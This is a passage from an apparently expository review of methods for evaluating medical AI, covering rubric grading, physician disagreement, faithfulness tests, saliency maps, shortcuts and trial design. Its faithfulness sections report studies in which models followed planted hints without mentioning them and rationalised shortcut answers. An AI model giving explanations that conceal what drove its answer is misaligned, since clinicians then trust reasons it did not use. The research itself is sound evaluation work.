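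Chen and colleagues also ran a small test whose result seems to support using exams. Across three models, MedQA scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on 100 case challenges published in a medical journal. With only three models, unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in five. The case challenges are also closer to exam questions than to hospital notes.

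### Rubrics that physicians write and grade

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer. For the man with chest tightness, one criterion might be that the reply tells him to get medical help today. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses physician-written rubrics to score replies to health conversations. Each criterion is worth −10 to +10 points, with negative points for harmful content. Unlike multiple-choice questions, rubrics can allow for several good replies, but physicians have to decide whether a reply meets each criterion.

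Physicians often disagree about whether an AI's reply meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements, made by 186 physicians using 34 shared criteria. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply to one conversation, judged on one criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

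Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in these yes-or-no judgements into three parts. Only 2.4% came from some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% came from some criteria being easier to meet. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, plus random inconsistency.

That interpretation is too broad, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. If every physician agrees that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference also ends up in the remainder. The published rates allow a rough estimate of its size. With two graders per case, disagreement accounts for about (0.225 / 2) / (0.77 × 0.23), or 64%, of all the variation. The other 36% comes from differences between cases on which the graders agree, and the criteria explain about 16 points of that. So about 20 of the 82 points in the remainder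 are probably real differences between replies.

Disagreement is still the largest part, and the researchers could explain little of it. Before the analysis, other physicians had sorted some of the conversations by kind of uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where missing facts or clearer wording could have resolved the uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where only the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The quality of the reply explains about as much, because physicians disagreed most often over borderline replies. The wording of the criteria explains about 1%. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a reliable difference.

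Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling the information gaps in test conversations. This would probably raise agreement, but real patients leave out important facts, and noticing what is missing is part of giving good advice. An evaluator who supplied the man's full medical history would be testing an easier task.

Some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but the data can't show how much because no physician graded the same case twice. In a breast biopsy study that the researchers cite, pathologists who re-examined slides with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

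### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose two physicians each agree with most physicians on 80% of yes-or-no criteria, and their departures from the majority are independent. Both give the majority answer on 64% of criteria (0.8 × 0.8) and both depart from it on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree with each other on 68%. A system that always gives the majority answer agrees with each physician on only 80%.

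An evaluator who expected a system to agree with a physician 100% of the time would blame the system for the physician's departures. If a system matched one physician 90% of the time, the evaluator should check whether it had learned that physician's habits.

Physicians depart from the majority view more often on some replies than on others, because some replies are clearly good or bad and others divide opinion. If the same two physicians always gave the majority view on half the criteria and gave it 60% of the time on the rest, they would still give it 80% of the time on average, but they would agree with each other on 76% of cases, instead of the 68% expected if departures were spread evenly. The agreement rate therefore only gives a range for the ceiling. If HealthBench's physicians are interchangeable, their agreement of 77.5% is compatible with a ceiling from about 78% to 87%.

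Adding graders raises the ceiling. In the first example, it reaches 94% when advice is scored against the majority judgment of five physicians. But the ceiling limits agreement with the graders, which isn't the same as quality. A system that recognised a danger most physicians overlook would score below the ceiling because it would disagree with the majority.

### Grading by another model

Physicians are too slow and expensive to grade every reply from new systems, so developers often have a language model do it. When GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench replies, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its F1 score, averaged over "met" and "not met" judgements, was 0.709, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. This is reasonable evidence that the model can stand in for a physician on these criteria,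 but it doesn't show that the grades from either are correct.

Percentage agreement can make a useless grader look good. Physicians marked 77% of HealthBench criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with each other. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero, while the physicians' kappa is about 0.36. In an audit of 21 model graders that Jiang and colleagues cite, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. The audit also found that graders could answer consistently and still favour whichever reply came first.

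Splitting a vague question into several yes-or-no questions seems to help graders agree. In another cited study, this raised average agreement between 12 model graders by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was again raw agreement, so the real gain may be smaller.

### Which parts of reasoning the rubrics score

In their review of scoring tools, Jiang and colleagues divide clinical reasoning into six parts and ask which parts existing tools measure. They don't claim that doctors' thinking is divided this way. A single reviewer chose the sources, so the review may omit some tools.

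| Part of clinical reasoning | What existing tools score | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising the patient's problem | How clearly a clinical note sets it out | Evidence that tools made for trainee doctors work on AI text |
| Weighing diagnoses and treatments | Whether the answer is safe and complete, or resembles an expert's reasoning | Anything learned at the bedside, since the tests use only text |
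| Following events over time | Whether the order of events and the trends are right | Whether the model notices that a later record replaces an earlier one |
| Responding to a changed fact | Whether the diagnosis changes when one decisive detail does | Long records, and fields other than maternal and child health |
| Handling uncertainty | Whether a "possible" finding stays "possible" | Uncertainty that should change as new records arrive |
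| Giving its real reasons | Whether removing a written step changes a multiple-choice answer | Tests on free text; a rubric can't measure this from the text alone |

The third row matters in hospitals. If a first scan suggests a blood clot and a second rules it out, a summary that lists both in the right order could get full marks for chronology and still leave the patient on blood thinners.

A total score can also hide a dangerous omission. Suppose a rubric for the man with chest tightness gives 10 points for sending him to get help today and 2 points for each of nine smaller things, such as a clear explanation. A reply that does all nine but lets him wait earns 18 of 28 points, the same as a reply that sends him for help today but does only four of the smaller things. Jiang and colleagues describe a test with five difficult scenarios and 184 criteria in which models met 80% to 90% of the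 simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those most important for safety.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) has raters score replies from 1 to 5 in seven areas: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnosis, time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Raters also flag any safety-critical error separately, and good scores elsewhere can't cancel the flag. Before reading the replies, evaluators write a key for each case that lists the essential actions and the acceptable alternatives. Raters then judge each reply by what was known at the time, not by the eventual diagnosis.

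The team calls its target "expressed" reasoning because raters can score only the reasoning shown in the reply. The team has not yet tested whether raters using the rubric agree with each other, or whether its scores are related to patient outcomes. Combining more parts of reasoning in one rubric improves coverage, but an evaluator still has to check each part.

### A procedure for evaluating written advice

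1. **Define the clinical task.** State who asks, what the system can see, what decision follows and which errors would be dangerous. "Tells adults with new symptoms how soon to seek care" is specific enough to test, but "gives good medical advice" isn't.

2. **Sample real cases.** Take them from the people who will use the system, and keep the missing facts and irrelevant details. A random sample shows typical performance. Rare emergencies need an extra sample, because a random one may contain hardly any.

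3. **Use several graders.** Have at least three physicians judge each case without knowing which system wrote the reply, and give each of them some cases twice. If the graders differ in reliability, a method like the Dawid-Skene procedure can replace the majority vote. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, adapt it to scoring AI systems by keeping each probability as partial credit, so a reply that is 80% likely to be acceptable earns 0.8 of a point.

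4. **Report the variation by grader and by case.** Publish the agreement rate with kappa, and show clear and disputed cases separately. The statistical model should include a term for the individual case, so that real differences between replies don't count as disagreement. If the aim is to compare systems, rank them again using random subsets of the graders. Bonagiri and colleagues propose the average correlation between these rankings and the full one as a measure of stability. If the leader changes when one physician drops out, the study hasn't found a winner.

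5. **Check any model grader against new physicians.** Their judgements must have played no part in choosing the grader's instructions or examples, and the cases should be new too. Jiang and colleagues recommend the same discipline for the rubric itself, which evaluators should stop changing before they test agreement on unseen replies. Report the grader's misses on safety-critical criteria separately, because they may be too few to affect its overall agreement.

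6. **Test whether scores predict results in care.** A hospital can compare benchmark scores with performance on its own records, and Alaa and colleagues point out that it could publish the result without sharing the records. The next step is to see whether patients who receive higher-scoring advice get suitable care sooner. A simple comparison could mislead, since the patients with the most complicated problems may get both the lowest-scoring replies and the worst outcomes. Randomly assigning patients to a higher-scoring or a lower-scoring system avoids this, provided that both are safe enough to use.

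## Testing an AI whose internal variables cannot be observed

A physician can judge whether an AI's explanation makes medical sense, but can't tell from the text whether that reasoning produced the answer. A chatbot might send the man with chest tightness to hospital "because the tightness comes on with effort" when it would have sent any man of his age who mentioned his chest. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. Jiang and colleagues recommend measuring it in a separate experiment, because a reply can be correct and complete even if its stated reasoning had no effect on the answer. A model that is right for a bad reason may fail at another hospital, where the pattern it relied on is no longer associated with the disease.

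The possible experiments depend on what the evaluator can get at.

| Situation | Example | Tests it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer gives no access to the model's internals | Software that a hospital rents | Changing the input and recording the output; comparing results between hospitals and groups of patients |
| The internals are accessible but have no known clinical meaning | A chest X-ray model that anyone can download | The same tests, plus heatmaps checked against a randomised model, and reading and altering the internal numbers |
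| The model offers reasons that may not have produced its answer | A chatbot that explains its diagnosis | Deleting the findings it cites; adding a misleading hint; removing steps from its reasoning, if the software allows that |

A commercial chatbot usually offers reasons and keeps its internals closed, so evaluators can test those reasons only from the outside.

### Changing one clinical fact

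1. Before running the model, clinicians choose a fact that should affect the answer and write down how. If the man's chest feels tight at rest and not just on the stairs, the advice should become more urgent.
2. The evaluator changes that fact, along with anything that has to change with it, so that the case remains possible.
3. The model answers both versions several times, because many language models vary their answers to the same question.
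4. The evaluator repeats the test with a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the man's name.

The model fails if its advice stays the same after the first change or shifts after the second. Evaluators need to know only that tightness at rest is more worrying, not whether this man has heart disease. The test is therefore especially useful when the reference standard is poor.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses both kinds of change, altering clinical facts and adding demographic details before the case. It also warns against combining two abilities into one score, because a model may cite facts that support its answer and still be unable to identify a realistic change that would make a different answer more appropriate.

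### Deleting a finding the model cites

Suppose a model cites fever as a reason for its diagnosis in 60 cases. The evaluator deletes fever from each case description and asks again, and 12 answers change. This shows that fever affected the answer in 20% of the cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%. The model may still have used fever in the other 48 cases.

In some of the 48 cases where deleting the fever did not change the answer, another finding may have been enough to produce the same answer. If a model diagnoses infection whenever a patient has either a fever or a high white-cell count, deleting one of them does not change the diagnosis for a patient who has both. The evaluator can find such cases by deleting findings together. Suppose that deleting only the white-cell count leaves 30 of the 48 answers unchanged, and that deleting the fever as well changes 18 of those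 30. Fever then made a difference in those 18 cases and in the 12 where deleting it alone changed the answer, which is at least 30 of the 60 cases. An answer may also stay the same because the description still implies a fever, for example by mentioning chills.

Other errors make the first figure too high. If the model answers the 60 original cases a second time and 5 answers change, chance probably accounts for about 5 of the 12 changes. A deletion can also change an answer because it leaves a gap in the text, whatever the missing words were.

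### Two studies of medical examination questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three closed models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical licensing-exam questions from MedQA. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and quote the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then removed one quoted part at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

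They also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they interpret as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. For ChatGPT, the rates differed by 28 percentage points, but it had only 8 wrong answers to correct. The published figures imply that deletions spoiled about 5% of its 92 right answers and corrected about a third of the 8 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 2 points overall. Wrong answers may also be less stable than right ones, so that almost any disturbance can change them.

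A second experiment gives clearer evidence that explanations omit factors that influenced the answer. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did. The researchers also tried a subtler cue, in which the correct answer to every example question was option B. It had almost no effect, although similar cues had misled older models.

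*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts it cited as the basis for its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. They report that only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary, meaning that the answer changed without them. The share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. They call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them.

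Random variation between runs could produce much of the same pattern. The researchers also asked each model every unaltered question ten times and measured how consistently it answered. If a model gives its usual answer in 73% of runs, two runs must disagree at least 27% of the time. The third column below shows the result of this calculation for each model, based on its published consistency.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Minimum disagreement between two unaltered runs | Cited concepts whose removal changed the answer |
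| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma | 87% | 4% | 23% |
| MiniMax | 83% | 9% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 8% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 27% | 28% |

If the deletion test used the same settings as the repeated runs, chance could explain nearly all of OpenBioLLM's changes and most of MiniMax's. Chance would also change wrong answers more often than right ones, because models tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong. Easy questions may add to this difference if they contain several clues that each point to the right answer, since removing one would not change the answer.

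Some of the cited concepts could not be deleted in any normal sense. In the study's worked example, DiGeorge syndrome counted as a necessary concept, but it was the model's diagnosis and doesn't appear in the printed case. Pairs of models in the study agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. Much of the difference between models may be in wording, because one model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly.

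### When correct answers come with faithful reasoning

Human judgements of faithfulness show the opposite pattern. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed about 1,300 explanations, mostly of non-medical answers, that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It reports that 86% of the explanations for correct answers were labelled faithful, compared with 55% for incorrect ones.

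Angdembay and colleagues also examined a common deletion-based score, which measures how much the answer depends on each written step. Unfaithful explanations tended to score higher than faithful ones, so the score was worse than guessing at telling them apart (area under the ROC curve 0.35). They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while an explanation built around a chosen answer fails without it. If so, a low deletion score may indicate that the model solved the problem.

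These labels are an imperfect reference standard too, because the people who assigned them couldn't observe how the models reached their answers. This study's deletion test also removed steps from the model's reasoning, while the medical studies removed facts from the question. Even so, the low scores for correct medical answers are weak evidence that the models rationalised them.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning explains a model

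*Chain-of-thought* is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this reasoning isn't enough to explain a model unless someone has tested the reasoning itself. They count an explanation as faithful only if its steps affect the answer and it includes every critical factor. Models compute along many paths at once, but a written chain can describe only one or a few of them. The researchers used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought and checked the medical ones by hand. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a method or safety claim depended on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation.

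Much of the case against such reasoning comes from tests with hints, like the one on closed medical models. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation may omit a hint and be incomplete without being false. In their experiments on small models and general-knowledge questions, the hint test classed at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. For some models, other tests classed more than half of these unfaithful explanations as faithful. Hints could also influence the answer through the written reasoning without being explicitly mentioned in it.

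When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts in nearly 90% of cases. The other models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata. The chance that another attempt would mention the hint is little help to a doctor who reads only one explanation.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation can leave out detail and that written reasoning is useful for monitoring models. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful. They mostly disagree about how much an omission matters, which in medicine depends on how the reader will use the explanation. If a chatbot copies a diagnosis from a colleague's note in the patient's record but lists only the symptoms as its reasons, the doctor will mistake the diagnosis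 for an independent second opinion. That omission is serious even if every listed symptom played some part.

Asking for reasons can also make the answers worse. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text, such as extracting a diagnosis from a patient's notes. Of these models, 82 scored lower when told to reason step by step than when they answered directly. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1, and weaker models generally lost more. The study measured the accuracy of the answers, not the faithfulness of the explanations, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a hospital that tests a model with explanations switched on and then uses it with them switched off is testing a different system from the one it uses for patients.

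### Checking heatmaps against a randomised model

Image models often come with a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of a scan that supposedly influenced the result. A heatmap that covers the tumour looks convincing, but some methods produce similar pictures whatever the model has learned. The randomised-model check works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap for a scan with the trained model.
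2. Replace the model's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing it learned remains.
3. Make a new heatmap for the same scan after each replacement.
4. Compare the heatmaps. If the last one still resembles the first, the method is mostly responding to the scan and not to the model.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran this check on eight heatmap methods. A method passed if its heatmaps from the trained and random models differed more than its heatmaps for two different patients. Five of the eight failed on X-rays of collapsed lungs, and two failed on X-rays of pneumonia. XRAI, the method whose heatmaps overlapped best with the marked disease, failed on both. For collapsed lungs, most of the methods also located the disease no better than a single fixed map of where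 it usually appears.

Passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the model. To find out whether it marks the regions that affect the answer, evaluators can cover parts of the image and see which ones change the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this with models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. They covered small patches of each image one at a time and compared the results with heatmaps of the model's *attention*, the weights it gives to parts of its input. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time, so the image had almost no influence for its heatmaps to show.

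The researchers also stress that none of these heatmaps placed more than 22% of its weight inside the areas radiologists had outlined. That figure is weaker evidence, because one of the two conventional X-ray classifiers they used as good examples reached only 21%.

Tests of heatmaps, which are meant to show the image regions a model relies on, can give different results depending on how the evaluator hides those regions. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested heatmaps for a breast MRI model by removing the most highlighted regions first and tracking the model's confidence. A lower average confidence means a better heatmap. When the regions were painted black, the best heatmap method scored 0.346 and random removal scored 0.355, so the heatmap looked little better than chance. When the model skipped the regions instead, the best method scored 0.336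 and random removal scored 0.512. Black patches probably disrupt the model wherever they are, because its training images had none. Evaluators should try several ways of hiding a region before they judge a heatmap.

Another approach is to test heatmaps only where we know what they should highlight. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) keeps an X-ray only if editing the area that experts marked changes the model's answer. A good heatmap should highlight that area. However, this excludes the X-rays that worry hospitals most, where the model relies on something else.

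### Reading a concept from the internals and then altering it

Evaluators who have a model's files can check whether its internal numbers contain a clinical concept, such as an enlarged heart.

1. They run X-rays with and without enlarged hearts through the model and record the numbers at one of its layers, called *activations*.
2. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from those numbers.
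3. They test the probe on new X-rays and compare it with probes trained on shuffled labels.
4. They push the activations in the direction that the probe associates with an enlarged heart and see whether the model's output changes as expected.
5. They repeat this with a push of the same size in a random direction.

The first three steps show only that the concept can be decoded. Suppose a model reduces each X-ray to two numbers, *a* for the size of a shadow and *b* for the patient's age, and calculates risk as 2*a* + 0*b*. A probe can read the age perfectly from *b*, but changing *b* does not change the risk. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of language models outside medicine, makes the same point and calls reading and altering together a strictly stronger test than either alone.

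*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which examines failures of medical language models, cites an example from triage. The model's internal numbers separated hazardous cases from others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to use that information. The model may still have used it, because it may use the concept in a more complicated way than the interventions allowed for, or store it in several places.

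A probe also inherits the weaknesses of its labels. If evaluators trained one to detect pain using Abbey scale ratings, it would detect whatever that scale measures, even if that differs from pain.

### Race, hospital markers and other shortcuts

Race is the best-known decodable concept in medical imaging. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. On X-rays from other sources, the models achieved areas under the ROC curve of 0.91 to 0.99. Body mass index and the mix of diseases explained little of this performance, and the models still worked on heavily filtered images. The study showed that the images contain information about race, but it did not show that models trained to diagnose disease use that information.

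Later work has partly filled that gap. Glocker and colleagues found in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) that reading race from a diagnostic model's internals cannot establish whether the model uses it. They also found that differences in error rates between groups shrank after adjusting for the groups' make-up and rates of disease. In 2024, Lotter traced part of the racial signal to how hospitals take and process X-rays. The same year, Yang and colleagues reported in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that diagnostic models do use demographic shortcuts. Correcting for them made models fairer on data like the training data, but the improvement often didn't carry over to new hospitals.

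A *shortcut* is any feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) describes a clear case. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another institution. Ranking patients only by where their X-ray came from gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.86. The model could identify the source almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place on the image. Its area under the curve for detecting pneumonia was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places but only 0.82 at a third.

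An evaluator can look for shortcuts by first training a small model to predict the hospital or scanner from the image. If the model succeeds, a shortcut is available. To find out whether the AI uses it, the evaluator can cover the hospital's marker on an X-ray, or paste one hospital's marker onto another's X-rays, and see whether the AI's score changes. Some differences between hospitals can't be edited out, so the evaluator should also test the AI on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data.

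Tests against a reference standard set by human readers can miss a shortcut that those readers share. Staff often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to move. If radiologists recognise a portable image and are then quicker to call a faint shadow pneumonia, an AI that does the same will agree with them. Editing the image can still reveal the shortcut, because this test compares the AI's answer on the edited image only with its answer on the original.

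### Subgroup calibration and abstention

Two further checks need only the AI's outputs and the patients' results. *Subgroup calibration* compares predicted and observed risk separately for each group, such as women over 70 or patients from one clinic. Suppose an AI gives a 20% risk to 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 300 people in the first group and 100 in the second are ill. Overall, 400 of 2,000 are ill, so the AI looks perfectly calibrated, but it underestimates the risk in the first group and overestimates it in the second. Results for small groups are less reliable because a few cases can change the observed rate a lot.

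Errors in the reference standard can make this check inaccurate. Suppose the true risk is 20% in both groups, but the reference standard detects 90% of cases in one and 60% in the other. The observed rates will be 18% and 12%, so an AI that correctly predicts 20% for both will appear to overestimate the second group's risk. If a developer lowered its predictions to match the observed rate, the AI would underestimate risk for the patients whose disease doctors already miss more often.

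*Abstention* means the AI declines to answer when it is uncertain and passes the case to a person. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If it declines the 200 cases it is least certain about, and these include 50 of the errors, its error rate on the remaining 800 falls from 10% to about 6%. Declining 200 cases at random would leave it at about 10%. Evaluators should report both how many cases the AI declines and its errors on the rest for each patient group, because an AI that declines 40% of one clinic's cases saves that clinic little work.

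Abstention can also make an AI look more accurate only because the remaining labels are more reliable. In the chest X-ray study by Elangovan and colleagues, other radiologists matched the panel's label far more often when the panel was unanimous. An AI that declined the disputed images would therefore appear more accurate on the rest, even if it read both kinds equally well. Abstention does not protect against shortcuts either, because an AI that relies on a hospital's marker can be very confident when it is wrong.

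### The dispute over black-box medical AI

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demonstrated accuracy can be enough to justify using an AI whose workings cannot be observed. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works. Theories about why a treatment should work have often turned out to be wrong, so London trusts careful testing more than a plausible explanation.

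The comparison between AI and drugs is strongest when the evidence for both is similar. Doctors trusted aspirin because patients got better. An AI that has improved patients' health in a randomised trial has comparable support. If an AI has only agreed with imperfect labels, the argument is much weaker, because some of that agreement may come from copying the labels' mistakes.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly, such as a short scoring system. She argues that a simplified explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely accurate one would be the model itself. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs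 are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

Her position has an advantage when the labels are poor, because people can spot a fault without better labels. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Those patients did die less often, but only because hospitals gave them more intensive care. This pattern would have improved the model's score in a test against recorded deaths, but a doctor reading the model could see at once that acting on it was dangerous.

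An understandable model can still measure the wrong thing. The pain app PainChek adds up its items, which is easy to understand but doesn't show that the total rises and falls with pain. A simple formula that predicted medical spending would also have disadvantaged Black patients, and people reading the formula would have noticed only if they knew that the label was cost.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) questions whether current methods can explain single decisions. It points out that a heatmap may show which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature of that part mattered. Doctors tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for themselves. The paper recommends thorough validation instead, though it still supports using explanations to study a model's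 overall behaviour. The later heatmap studies largely support its doubts. But validation usually means comparison with a reference standard, so it gives less assurance when a condition cannot be measured directly, which is when doctors might most want an explanation.

For conditions that can't be measured directly, tests that compare an AI's outputs with one another deserve more weight than they usually get. They can reveal errors even when nobody knows the patient's true state, although they can't show that the AI is right. An evaluator of PainChek could film the same resident twice within a minute, once by a window and once under a ceiling lamp. If the scores on the nine facial items differed consistently with the lighting across many residents, the app would be responding to something other than pain.

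## Choosing and validating the outcome of a trial

An AI can be accurate, well calibrated and free of shortcuts without helping patients. It helps only if it changes a patient's treatment for the better. Clinicians may ignore its advice, follow it when it is wrong, or use it to find disease that never needed treating. A randomised trial can reveal these problems if the researchers choose an outcome that matters to patients or reliably predicts one that does.

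### Why accuracy may not reach the patient

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors who had it scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but barely benefited, perhaps because they didn't ask for those answers or didn't believe them.

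Other doctors have trusted AI too much. Sánchez cites an experiment in which mammogram readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which bad advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Both studies were small or artificial, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

Suppose an AI flags 90 of 100 cancers. A radiologist working alone finds 80, including 8 of the 10 that the AI misses. If she ignores the AI, she finds 80. If she looks only at the areas it flags and accepts every flag, she finds 90. If she accepts every flag and also reads the rest of each image as carefully as before, she finds 98. The AI's sensitivity is 90% in all three cases, so a study of the AI alone can't show how many cancers a radiologist will find when using it.

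### Clinicians with the AI against clinicians without it

A trial should compare clinicians who have the AI with clinicians who don't, and measure what happens to their patients. For a sepsis alert, the *estimand*, the exact quantity the trial aims to estimate, might be the difference in 28-day mortality between patients on wards with the alert and those on wards without it. The trial should count every patient, including those whose alert a nurse dismissed and those who arrived while the software was down. If it excluded them, it would estimate the effect of an alert that always works and is always followed, rather than the effect a hospital could expect in practice.

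The effect can also change as clinicians get used to the AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects. In a made-up example to illustrate them, researchers compare four groups of doctors on the same day, six months into a trial.

| Doctors' experience with the AI | Correct decisions that day |
| --- | --- |
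| Never had it | 80% |
| Have it today for the first time | 88% |
| Have had it throughout | 84% |
| Had it until yesterday, but not today | 77% |

The *immediate effect* is 8 percentage points (88 − 80). The *habituation effect* is −4 (84 − 88), because doctors who are used to the AI do worse with it than newcomers. These add up to the *global effect* of 4 points (84 − 80), which is what a hospital would gain by giving everyone the AI. The *skilling effect* is −3 (77 − 80), so doctors who lose the AI do worse than if they had never had it.

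The other figures show that the AI could help twice as much if doctors kept using it as they did on the first day. The global effect of 4 points alone would look like a modest success. None of these figures shows why the benefit shrank. Doctors may have started to accept every suggestion or to ignore most of them, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

Many trials decide at random, case by case, whether the doctor sees the AI's advice, so each doctor has the AI about half the time. This can give a wrong estimate of the AI's effect. If half the exposure produces half of each change, the doctors in the example will be right in 86% of assisted cases and 78.5% of unassisted ones. The measured benefit will be 7.5 points, although the true global effect is 4.

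Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to estimate all four effects. Some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at staggered times, and some stop at staggered times. This leaves fewer clinicians for estimating the global effect, so a small trial may do better with only the always and never groups. The method also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout and that clinicians don't influence one another, which is hard to ensure on a ward. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changing behaviour.

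In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients that Sánchez describes, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a different study, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. Using AI may have weakened the doctors' own skills, but the patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods. Estimating the effect on skill properly requires a comparison with doctors who worked during the same periods but never had the AI.

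### The heart-rhythm drugs that raised the death rate

Trials are often too short or too small to measure the outcome that matters most. They instead measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. The outcome it stands in for, such as death or disability, is the *target outcome*. About 60% of the FDA's new drug approvals over the past two decades relied on surrogates, according to *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, a 2026 report by Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research.

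The best-known failure of a surrogate outcome involved premature heartbeats. Heart-attack survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. Many doctors reasonably assumed that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by giving patients either one of the drugs or a placebo. The trial compared only patients whose premature beats had already responded to a drug, which was the most favorable case for using the beats as a surrogate for survival.

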